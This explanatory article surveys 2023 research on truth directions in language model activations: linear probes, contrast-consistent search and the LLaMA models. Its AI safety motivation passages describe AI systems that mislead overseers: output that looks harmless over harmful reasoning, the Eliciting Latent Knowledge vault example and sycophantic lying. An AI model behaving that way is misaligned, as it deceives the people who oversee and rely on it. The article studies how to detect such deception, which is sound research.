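# Why several teams found truth directions in language models in 2023: LLaMA weights, shared tools and chance

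## The 2023 findings and the question of their timing

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and it computes a great many numbers on the way to each prediction. Between December 2022 and November 2023 several research teams reported that these numbers carry information about truth: an observer who reads them can often tell whether a statement that the model has just processed is true or false. Several of the teams found that true and false statements separate along a single direction in the space of these numbers, which researchers now call a truth direction. The first of the main studies dates from December 2022 and the rest from 2023:

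- December 2022: contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that looks for a truth direction without labels, using pairs of opposite answers.
- April: Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When its Lying*, trained a classifier to sort true statements from false ones.
- June: inference-time intervention, a technique that shifts a model's internal numbers while it runs, to make its answers more truthful.
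- October: Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, read and altered a range of concepts inside models, honesty among them.
- October: *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of how simple true and false statements are laid out inside a model.
- November: Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, looked for the parts of a model that matter when it follows an instruction to lie.

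The six reports describe somewhat different things. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a small neural network, which can separate true statements from false ones even if no single direction does. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) accordingly sorts the early work into a method without labels, linear classifiers with labels, and non-linear classifiers. Researchers still dispute how far any one direction carries over from one kind of statement to another. But the studies are similar enough in aim and method that the appearance of so much of this work within twelve months needs explaining. Models could already make statements on a wide variety of topics by 2021, when *Truthful AI*, a long paper on standards for what AI systems assert, used OpenAI's GPT-3 as its standard example.

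### Layers, activations and directions

Suppose someone gives a model the sentence "The city of Paris is in France." The model splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information from earlier positions in the sentence into each list and outputs new lists of the same length. The model then uses the last layer's list at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

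The list of numbers at a given layer and position is called an activation. OPT-6.7b, the Meta model that Azaria and Mitchell used, has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers. If each word and the full stop count as one token, the sentence about Paris produces roughly a million numbers. Anyone looking for a representation of truth among them has to choose which layers and positions to examine.

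The token position is easier to choose than the layer. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the final token's activations can draw on the whole sentence. Poulis and colleagues, like several teams before them, therefore read the activations at the closing full stop. Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that layers near the input probably represent low-level features of the text and that the last layer mainly serves to produce the next token, so they tried several layers from the middle upwards.

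Azaria and Mitchell argue that a model trained only to predict text may still contain information about truth, because that information helps with prediction. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is rather likely to go on to call this a misconception from the past. After "The Earth orbits the sun", it is more likely to turn to the other planets. A model that distinguished true statements from false ones would predict both continuations better. This is a reason to look for such information, but it leaves open what form the information would take.

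The idea of a direction supplies a form. Take the true sentence about Paris and a false partner, "The city of Paris is in Australia", and record the activation at the full stop of each, in the same layer. Each activation is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and an arrow runs from the false point to the true one. For any further statement one can now measure how far along the arrow its own point lies. Write *h* for the statement's activation, *μ* for the average activation over a set of statements, and *w* for the arrow. The score is

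*w* · (*h* − *μ*),

that is, subtract the average, multiply each number by the matching number in *w*, and add up the results. A positive score puts the statement on the true side and a negative score on the false side. Poulis and colleagues define a truth direction in just this way, except that they get *w* by fitting a linear probe (a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations) to many labelled statements instead of one pair.

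One pair would prove nothing, because the two sentences differ in more than truth. They also name different countries, and their place names appear together in ordinary writing at different rates. The arrow mixes all of these differences. Adding more statements is not enough to fix this, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions some direction will separate almost any four thousand points into two groups, even if a coin toss decided which group each belongs to. The claim that a truth direction exists is therefore meaningful only when it is about statements that were not used to find the direction. If *w* comes from sentences about cities, it should still put "Boron is used in the production of glass and ceramics" on the true side and "Indium is in the Lanthanide group" on the false side (both come from Azaria and Mitchell's collection). It should also put "The city of Paris is not in Australia"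 on the true side, although the two place names do not match. A direction that tracked only whether the names match would get this sentence wrong.

The idea of a truth direction is a special case of a more general view, which *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) states informally as the claim that high-level concepts correspond to directions in some representation space. If this view is right for a given concept, researchers should be able to read the concept by computing a score as above. They should also be able to steer the model, which means adding a multiple of *w* to the activations while the model runs and seeing whether its output changes. Zou and colleagues treat successful reading as evidence only of correlation. They require an experiment that manipulates the direction to show that the model uses the information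 the direction carries.

### Why outsiders need the weights

Researchers can't do any of this through a chat service, which returns only text, while the activations are computed on the company's machines. To record activations, a researcher has to run the model, and that requires its weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine what each layer does to the activations passing through it. A model has open weights if people outside the company can download these numbers and run the model themselves, even if the licence restricts what they may do with it. Employees of the company that trained a model can inspect it either way, so open weights matter mainly to everyone else.

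Someone without access to a model's weights can still study its truthfulness through its answers. Azaria and Mitchell mention asking the model the same question repeatedly, or in different wordings, and measuring how much the answers disagree. Their own method requires access to the weights but does not change them, and they describe this as a middle course between treating the model as a closed box and retraining it.

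Asking a model whether a statement is true may not be enough, because its output can differ from the information inside it. Azaria and Mitchell give one reason for this. A model produces one token at a time and cannot take a token back. If it has begun a sentence with "Pluto is the", it may well continue with "smallest", since Pluto was for decades the smallest planet. After that, few true endings remain. When they gave this opening to GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, it went on to call Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, which is false. A model could in principle produce such an error and still register it once the sentence was complete.

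A second reason comes from research on AI safety. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a later study of one of Meta's models, starts from the worry that a system might produce harmless-looking output while its underlying reasoning is harmful. Someone who monitors only the output would miss this.

### Truthfulness, honesty and correct answers

The titles of these studies speak of truth, lying and honesty more or less side by side, and the words need separating. *Truthful AI* offers definitions that several of the later papers adopted, directly or at second hand. In their strictest form they apply to every statement S:

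- A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- A system is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- A system is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

A model that believes Paris is in Australia, and says so, is honest but not truthful. If it has the same belief but answers "France" in order to mislead, its answer is truthful but the model is dishonest. By definition, a system that is honest and has no false beliefs must be truthful, since it states only what it believes. A false statement therefore involves either a false belief or dishonesty. Zou and colleagues divide failures of truthfulness into capability failures, in which the model expresses a mistaken belief, and dishonesty, in which it does not convey the belief it has. Checking answers only against the facts cannot distinguish between the two.

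Truth directions may not represent a model's beliefs. *Truthful AI* leaves open whether systems such as GPT-3 have beliefs at all. It suggests that a good way of ascribing them would pick out something that predicts what the system does when it acts competently, and that corresponds naturally to the computations causing its behaviour. A truth direction seems to be a candidate, but the labels in most of these experiments record whether a statement is true, not whether the model believes it. Poulis and colleagues, for instance, count a statement as true when it agrees with the answer key. A probe fitted to such labels finds whatever in the activations correlates with the facts, and calling that the model's belief is a further step. Where the model has a fact wrong, its belief should differ from what the probe was trained to find.

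Azaria and Mitchell's title describes an LLM (a large language model) as "lying", but most of their statements were sentences they had assembled from tables of facts, or obtained from ChatGPT, and then fed to the model. A model that processes someone else's false sentence has not lied. Campbell and colleagues come closer to the ordinary sense of the word, because they instructed a model to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They count the behaviour as dishonest only if the model is wrong clearly more often than it would be by guessing, reasoning that it can be so reliably wrong only by first estimating the truth and then reversing it.

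Researchers can give a model a statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", or a question with its answer, such as "What country is Paris in? France", and label either one. With the second, it is more natural to call the answer correct than to call the whole text true. Predicting whether an answer that the model itself produces will be correct is a different problem, and Poulis and colleagues treat it as a separate line of research. Among the early studies, Azaria and Mitchell worked mainly with free-standing statements, whereas Zou and colleagues took much of their material from question-and-answer tests. Two teams could thus both report a direction for truth and have measured somewhat different things.

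### What counts as an explanation

An enabling condition is a circumstance that made a finding possible, made it come sooner, or shaped its form. Each of the three requires its own kind of evidence.

Saying that a condition made the findings possible means that nobody could have made them without it. A single team that got the result without the condition would disprove this claim. Even if the claim is true, it may explain little about the timing of the findings. If researchers had already had a necessary tool for many years, something else must explain why they used it for this purpose in 2023.

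A condition that only made the findings come sooner did so by saving researchers time or money, or by drawing their attention to the problem. It must have arrived before the work began, which may have been months before the paper appeared, and the researchers must have used it or at least known about it.

Conditions that shaped the form of the work affected details such as which model a team studied, which statements or questions it used, and whether it only read a direction or also steered the model with it. This kind of influence is the easiest to document, since papers report such choices, but it is also easy to overrate, because a team that used one model might have been able to do the same study with another.

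All three raise the question of what would probably have happened without the condition. The answer depends on what replacements were available and on how narrowly the finding is described. Many routes might have led to the broad finding that truth can be read from a model's activations. A narrower finding, that shifting this model's activations along certain directions raises its score on this test, trivially required that model and that test. Much of the disagreement over causes is probably about which of these findings needs explaining.

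The timing has five main possible explanations. The linear probe gave researchers a simple way to check whether activations carry a given property. Later teams may have taken up their problem from the paper on contrast-consistent search, the earliest item on the list above. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 and Llama 2 in July, which gave people outside the large companies access to the weights of capable models. Free software, such as the TransformerLens library that Poulis and colleagues still use, saved teams from writing their own code to record and alter activations. And TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions written to draw out common human misconceptions, gave teams a shared test for showing that their methods worked.

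## The linear probe and what it costs to run

A linear probe turns the search for truth in a model's activations into an ordinary exercise in classification. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect statements and label each one 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
2. Run the model once over each statement. It need not write anything in reply.
3. Pick a layer and store the activation at the closing full stop, so that each statement yields one list of numbers.
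4. Fit a classifier that predicts the labels from the stored lists.
5. Test the classifier on statements it has not seen, preferably about a topic that played no part in step 4.

The usual choice for step 4 is logistic regression. If *x* is the activation of a statement, the probe computes

*p* = sigmoid(*w* · *x* + *b*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *w* · *x* is the same kind of score as before, *b* is a constant, and *p* is the probability that the statement is true. The sigmoid only converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. Fitting means searching for the *w* and *b* that give the correct labels the highest probability. This search is quick and reliable because it can't get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall.

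An even simpler method needs no search. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

*θ* = (mean of true) − (mean of false).

*w* and *θ* often point in different directions. For example, take a model whose activations hold only two numbers. Suppose that truth shifts the activation by 2 along the first axis, and that a statement about a well-known city lies 4 further along both axes than one about an obscure city.

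| Statement | Activation | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, well-known city | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| False, well-known city | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| True, obscure city | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| False, obscure city | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference in means is (2, 0), which is exactly the shift that truth causes in this model. It classifies badly, because it ranks a false statement about a famous city above a true one about an obscure city. Logistic regression, if it runs for long enough, converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which here gives the direction (1, −1). This direction cancels out the effect of fame and classifies all four statements correctly, but it is 45 degrees away from the shift that truth causes.

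Logistic regression gives the better direction for sorting more statements of the same kind, but the difference in means is probably better for steering. Adding (2, 0) to the activation of the false statement about the famous city gives exactly the activation of the true one, whereas moving it along (1, −1) never reaches any of the other points. On a new topic, where the second axis may vary for some unrelated reason, the tilt may make the direction less accurate. Marks and Tegmark (2023) made this argument in *The Geometry of Truth* and named the simpler method mass-mean probing, after a technique in the June study of inference-time intervention. They also showed how to restore the tilt by multiplying *θ* by the inverse of the covariance matrix (a table of how the numbers in the activations vary together). They proved that for bell-shaped clouds of points with the same spread, this corrected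 direction is the one that logistic regression finds.

### What the procedure costs

Storing one layer's activations for 5,000 statements takes about 41 MB if each activation holds 4,096 numbers at two bytes a number (5,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes). All 32 layers take 1.3 GB, which fits on any laptop. At about ten tokens a statement, the model processes roughly a short novel's worth of text, once. The probe has 4,097 parameters, one for each number in the activation plus the constant *b*. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the study by Poulis and colleagues, has 7.8 billion, nearly two million times as many, and probing changes none of them. The main expense is a machine with enough memory to hold the model.

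A probe can be fitted on far fewer than five thousand statements. Poulis and colleagues fitted their probes for city statements on 1,116 examples. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect models' behaviour, fitted one direction on four sets of 354 statements in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. It then applied that direction unchanged to 15 fine-tuned models and got an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 on held-out statements in each. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value near 0 means that false statements almost always score higher than true ones.

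Fine-tuning, the obvious alternative, continues the model's own training on new examples. For every weight it updates, the computer needs a gradient (how far and which way to change that weight) and, with the usual software, two running averages. Lighter variants update only a small set of added weights, but they still have to carry the error signal back through the model. If a fine-tuned model sorts true statements from false ones, it may have learned to do so during the fine-tuning. A probe leaves the model unchanged, so its success implies either that the activations already held the information in an accessible form or that the probe computed the answer itself, though a weighted sum can compute very little.

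### A method from 2015 and 2016

Linear probing was not new in 2023. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical survey, traces the idea to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed lists of numbers that represent words) to predict grammatical properties and aspects of meaning. The name and the linear form come largely from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), a paper on image recognition. It compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error on new images fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

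Alain and Bengio also found that probes on the layers of a small, untrained network for reading handwritten digits cut the error from 8% to 2%. Random layers can make a property easier to read, so a high score does not show that the network has learned the property. Belinkov recounts that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control in 2019. It involves fitting the same probe again to randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorise, and subtracting the second score from the first. Linear probes usually did well by this measure, whereas more flexible ones often owed their accuracy to memorising. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) adds that larger probes need more data. Both findings gave researchers in 2022 good reason to begin with a linear probe.

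Belinkov's main reservation, which Zou and colleagues later shared, is that a probe trained separately from the model cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. By 2021, the method had a literature, standard controls and a well-known weakness. A team looking for truth inside a language model could have used the existing procedure then, so the fact that probing takes little compute cannot by itself explain why the findings came in 2023.

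Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, later applied the untrained-network check to truth probes. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and fitted four kinds of probe to statements about animals. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four with the real weights, so what the probes detect comes from the model's training.

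### *The Geometry of Truth*

Marks and Tegmark made the fullest case of 2023 for a truth direction. In the first version of their paper, from October 2023, they used LLaMA-13B and noted that many of the results seemed to hold in LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B too. A later version added Llama 2 13B, and the current one reports results for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The original result did not depend on the release of Llama 2, though a reader who knows only the current version could easily think it did.

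Marks and Tegmark thought that earlier studies had used confusing or ambiguous material, so they wrote simple statements that were clearly true or false. Their main set has 1,496 sentences about the locations of cities with more than half a million inhabitants. Each country appears about as often in the false sentences as in the true ones, so the country name alone doesn't reveal whether a sentence is true. Another 354 sentences translate Spanish words, and Marks, who speaks Spanish, removed the ambiguous ones by hand. Two sets of 1,980 sentences each compare numbers, one using "larger than" and the other "smaller than". Other sets negate the city and translation sentences or join two city sentences with "and" or "or". Marks and Tegmark also used three messier datasets from other researchers as harder tests.

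Another set contains no factual claims. It consists of text generated by LLaMA-13B in which the last token is either the most likely continuation or the hundredth most likely. The set helps check whether a probe for truth instead detects text to which the model assigns high probability. False statements can be more probable than true ones, since LLaMA-13B assigns a higher probability to "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four".

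Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a cloud of points varies most, without using labels. When Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations from their own datasets along the top two directions, true and false statements formed separate groups. After they removed the top few directions, a linear probe could recover almost no information about truth from what remained. For uniform sentences like these, truth is one of the largest differences between the activations. In messier datasets, the top directions often tracked other things, such as sentence structure.

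The next test was whether probes worked on datasets they weren't fitted to. Probes fitted only to comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy in the first version, and more than 92% in the next. Probes fitted to city sentences and their negations averaged 86% accuracy across the test sets using the difference in means, 84% using contrast-consistent search (the unsupervised method of December 2022) and 73% using logistic regression. Probes fitted to likely and unlikely text generally did poorly, and did worst where true statements tended to be less likely text than false ones.

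Neither result shows whether the model uses the information, which was Belinkov's question, so Marks and Tegmark intervened on the model's activations. They first had to find out which ones to change. In the first version of their paper, they reasoned that the truth of a sentence should be represented above its last word and closing punctuation, partly because the model seemed to draw surprisingly heavily on the word "not" when processing full stops. In the next version, they tested the location by patching. They ran the model on two prompts that differed in whether a statement was true, copied one activation from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed. Only a small group of activations above certain tokens affected the answer.

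For the intervention, the prompt listed five Spanish translations, each labeled TRUE or FALSE, and then a sixth with no label. While LLaMA-13B processed the sixth, Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations at its last two tokens by adding or subtracting a multiple of a truth direction. They had derived the direction from sentences about cities, none of which concerned Spanish. For true statements, the model gave TRUE an average probability of 77% without the intervention, and FALSE an average of 89% after the subtraction.

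The table shows the model's lead for the wrong verdict over the right one, in percentage points, for the directions that matter most. A negative number means the right verdict was still ahead.

| Direction taken from | False statement: lead for TRUE | True statement: lead for FALSE |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | −45 | −55 |
| Cities and negations, difference in means | 43 | 79 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 39 | 18 |
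| Cities only, difference in means | 25 | 77 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference in means | 23 | 19 |

The right-hand column supports the two-dimensional example: logistic regression finds a direction that classifies statements fairly well but is poor at changing the model's output. In the left-hand column, Marks and Tegmark call the effect of the likelihood direction small and inconsistent, yet for false statements it did almost as well as the direction from city sentences alone. The pushes were also large. Each direction was scaled so that adding one unit would move the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one, and the best results took 15 units in one case and 9 in the other. But the same push applied to other statements in the prompt had no effect, so the direction does not simply make the model more likely to write TRUE.

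### The failures on negated statements

The direction from false to true for city sentences was roughly perpendicular to the direction for their negations, and the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were nearly opposite. Probes therefore transferred badly. In the published figures for Llama 2, a probe fitted to plain city sentences classified the negated ones with 75% accuracy in the 13B model and 37% in the 70B model (guessing gives 50%). A probe fitted to "larger than" sentences scored 7% on "smaller than" sentences in the 13B model. A probe must be using reliable information to be wrong 93% of the time, and a direction for "the first number is bigger" would produce this result.

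Marks and Tegmark favoured the explanation that the model has a general truth direction, along with other features whose relation to truth changes from set to set. They also considered that it might have no truth direction, only directions for features that go along with truth in particular sets, or that it might have a separate truth direction for each type of statement. To see why the first explanation fits, let *t* be the direction for truth and *a* a direction for the association between a city and its country, perpendicular to *t* and equally long. Plain sentences are true when the names match, so the probe finds *t* + *a*. Negated sentences are true when the names don't match, so it finds *t* − *a*. These two directions are perpendicular, as in the plots, and their sum is 2*t*. Fitting a probe to both sets should therefore cancel the association, and doing so did improve both transfer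 and the interventions.

Still, an account is hard to refute if a failure can be explained by positing another feature. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that uncertainty remains, and that their statements are too simple to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

### Truth or something that goes with it

The standing objection to this work is that a probe may find something correlated with truth, such as wording, rather than truth itself. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tried to predict the labels in these same datasets from short runs of letters and words, without a language model. Wording alone gave 97 to 99% accuracy on the two sets of number comparisons, so a high score within either set is almost no evidence that a probe has found truth. But wording did not explain why probes transfer to other datasets. When Garg fitted the wording classifier to the number sets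 and tested it on Spanish translations, it scored 49%, while the published probes reach 97%. The classifier scored 50% when fitted to city sentences with their negations and tested on negated translations, compared with 96% and 99% for the probes.

Whether a probe picks up a subtler correlate of truth depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe fitted to plain city sentences is nearly perfect on them from layer 4 onwards, but its AUROC on the negated versions is close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe works on both. The early probe evidently detects something like whether the names match, and a direction that also holds under negation forms later. Marks and Tegmark had seen a hint of this in LLaMA-13B, where the directions for plain and negated sentences were opposite at layer 8 and perpendicular by layer 10. A study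 that tests a single layer can therefore report success or failure depending on the layer it uses.

Whether a probe works also depends on the model. Bao and colleagues fitted probes to plain statements on six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four in Llama 2 13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that a consistent truth direction appears only in capable models. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar, and the 37% that Marks and Tegmark report for Llama 2 70B does not fit the trend well. The probes generalized to statements joined by "and", to multiple-choice and trivia questions, and somewhat less well to statements joined by "or". On trivia, keeping only the answers that a probe classified as true raised the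 share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, which is useful but far from reliable enough for lie detection.

Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and refitted their probes. For simple facts, the new direction was almost perpendicular to the old one. Instructions of this kind also made probes fitted to arithmetic work better on facts, so the direction found with the prompt was, at least here, more general. Harder statements limited the probes more than the change of prompt did. A probe fitted to claims about how many cities in a list of two are in a given country reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe fitted to the longer lists reached 0.82.

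Comparisons between whole tasks have produced the sharpest disagreement. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes mostly fail to transfer between tasks and that most pairs of directions have a cosine similarity below 0.5 (an angle of more than 60 degrees), and takes this as evidence against a universal geometry of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) reply that this does not follow, because a general direction may exist even if a probe fitted to one task misses it. Their probes, in Llama-3.3-70B, transferred well among five kinds of truth, including definitions, fiction and ethics. They did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. But one probe fitted to all the domains together did about as well on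 each as the specialised probes. The angle between two probes accounted for only 56% of the variation in transfer, while a version that gives more weight to the directions along which activations vary most accounted for 98%.

This reply defends the existence of a general direction, but a probe trained on examples from every domain has not had to generalise to a new one. Also, when Ying and colleagues steered the model, domain-specific directions made it more confident in correct answers, whereas the general direction made it slightly worse. The general direction may therefore play little part in producing truthful answers, even if a probe can use it to read truth in every domain.

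A model may also have more than one truth direction, and a method that returns one vector will find at most one of them. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for sets of perpendicular directions that each control a model's yes-or-no verdict on simple facts. In Qwen2.5-7B, intervening with sets of up to five directions reversed every verdict, but in the smaller Gemma-2-2B the share reversed fell to 27% with sets of five. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small language models, finds that a single axis falls further behind a full linear probe when the model cannot produce a larger share of the facts. In November 2026, *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* still described transfer between datasets as a challenge.

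Simple true and false statements separate along a direction in several models, and the separation carries over to new topics better than it would if it reflected only wording. This limited finding is enough for an account of the events of 2023. The broader claim that one direction works for all statements, prompts and tasks has much less support now than it seemed to have in October 2023.

### If cheap probes had not existed

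If nobody before 2023 had thought of fitting a small classifier to the activations of an unchanged model, the narrow finding would have been out of reach almost by definition. That finding is a direction *w* that separates true statements from false ones, and such a classifier, or a difference in means, is what produces *w*. The broad finding would also have been harder to establish, because fine-tuning cannot show what a model contained beforehand and questioning the model reveals only what it says. Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network rather than a linear classifier, but it is still a probe in the wider sense.

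If linear probes had not existed in 2023, a team with access to a model's activations and a reason to look for truth would probably have reinvented them in an afternoon. Logistic regression is decades old, and anyone with activations from true and false statements can subtract one average from the other. The findings did need a probing method, and the fact that this one is so easy to run helps explain why small teams could produce them. It also makes the agreement between the teams less surprising, because such an easy method will find some direction that correlates with truth in almost any tidy set of statements. But linear probes had been available since 2016 at the latest, so the timing must be due to the models that researchers could open or their reasons for looking.

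## Contrast-consistent search and the agenda it set

Logistic regression and the difference in means both need statements already labelled true or false. People can easily label sentences about cities, but they can't label answers to questions that a model can answer and they can't. For some researchers, those questions were the main reason to look for truth inside a model. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to find a truth direction from unlabelled text. It was published in December 2022, four months before the next of the main studies.

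### The question behind the method

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu had posed the underlying problem a year earlier in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch the diamond through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The system may have information that reveals the theft, but the people judging its answers see only the picture. If they train it to give answers that look right to them, it can score well by describing what the camera shows. The problem is to extract the information the system has rather than its prediction of what people would believe.

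Burns and colleagues point out that a model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and that a model trained to produce highly rated text may make errors that the raters can't detect. Making the model larger may not help, because it is still trained for something other than truth. A probe fitted to human labels has a similar weakness, because where the labellers are wrong, the best-fitting direction tracks what they believe.

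Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a solution that would work even in the worst case. Burns and colleagues, who discussed the long-term implications of their work with Christiano, treated the problem as an empirical one that researchers could make progress on with existing models.

### Finding a direction without labels

Their idea was that truth has a logical structure that few other features of a text are likely to share. "Yes" and "no" can't both be the correct answer to a clear-cut question, so the probabilities that a good probe assigns to the two answers should add up to 1. The method looks for a direction with this property:

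1. Write out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The two texts form a contrast pair, and exactly one of them is true.
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activation at the last token of each.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and the average of all the "No" texts from each "No" text.
4. Fit a linear probe that turns each result into a probability, choosing *θ* and *b* to minimise the loss below.

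Step 3, the normalisation, is needed because the two texts differ most obviously in their last word. A probe for "ends in Yes" would give every "Yes" text a probability of 1 and every "No" text a probability of 0. Each pair would add up to 1, even though the probe doesn't measure truth.

Write *p*⁺ for the probability that the "Yes" text is true and *p*⁻ for the probability that the "No" text is true. The loss for one question has two parts:

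consistency loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The method adds the two and averages the sum over all the pairs. No label appears anywhere in it.

A model whose activations hold only two numbers might give (3, 5) for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and (−0.5, −5) for "Are cats mammals? No". If the averages over the whole dataset are (1, 5) for the "Yes" texts and (1, −5) for the "No" texts, normalisation leaves (2, 0) and (−1.5, 0), which removes the effect of the last word. With *θ* = (1, 0) and *b* = 0, the probe gives *p*⁺ = sigmoid(2) = 0.88 and *p*⁻ = sigmoid(−1.5) = 0.18. The table compares this probe with some alternatives.

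| Probe | *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *θ* = (1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.004 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| *θ* = (−1, 0) | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.018 |

A useless probe can minimize either loss alone. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has zero consistency loss, and one that always outputs 0 has zero confidence loss. Adding the two losses rules out both solutions, and the lowest combined loss that any constant output can reach is 0.20.

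To answer the question, the method averages the two estimates of the probability of "yes": ½[*p*⁺ + (1 − *p*⁻)] = ½(0.88 + 0.82) = 0.85. This is above 0.5, so the answer is yes.

In the last row of the table, reversing *θ* gives the wrong answer without raising the loss. The loss is slightly lower here because the confidence loss favours small probabilities, a bias that a later paper from Google DeepMind corrected. A statement and its negation still have opposite truth values if we swap which one we call true, so the method can find an axis but can't tell which end of it is truth. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways on the test questions and reported the better result. Accuracy could therefore never fall below 50%, and the choice used one bit of information from the labels. They also described how to do without that bit. Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" produces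 a false statement, so the end where such sentences fall should be the false one.

### What the experiment found

Burns and colleagues tested six models that other groups had released between 2019 and 2021. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have an encoder, which processes the input text, and a decoder, which generates the output. RoBERTa and DeBERTa have only an encoder. Only GPT-J worked like today's chat models, predicting one token after another. The ten datasets covered the sentiment of reviews, the topic of a text, whether one sentence follows from another, the endings of short stories, questions about a passage, and common sense. The team mainly compared their method with zero-shot answering, which means giving the model a question without examples and taking the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. Calibrating the zero-shot predictions, by shifting the threshold so that half fall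 on each side, raised their average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. The team used logistic regression trained with labels as a ceiling.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean of these five | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |
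| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

The mean leaves out T0 because it was trained on nine of the ten datasets. CCS's average advantage of four percentage points over zero-shot answering is modest, and without T5 it falls to under two points. CCS also closed only about a quarter of the gap between zero-shot answering and the ceiling. However, its accuracy varied about half as much as zero-shot accuracy when the prompt was reworded.

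The most important result for eliciting latent knowledge came from a test with misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each real one to try to make the model answer wrongly too. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that the probe could still find the right answer when the model's output was wrong. However, a footnote reports that prefixes with correct answers had much the same effect, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than from the model following a bad example. CCS was also less robust when applied to the part of UnifiedQA that generates the answer, where its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

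CCS probes also transferred between tasks. A probe fitted only to Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the other datasets, slightly better than probes fitted to each dataset separately. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that models may represent truth independently of the task.

None of the six models was a LLaMA model, because Meta had not yet released any. The ten datasets did not include TruthfulQA, though the paper cites it as evidence that models repeat misconceptions. Few of the tests had much to do with facts about the world. For a film review, for example, the "true" statement was the one that correctly named the review's sentiment. The paper thus showed that correct answers to standard language tasks could be read from the models' activations without labels, but it did not establish that the models had a general truth direction.

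### What later studies took from it

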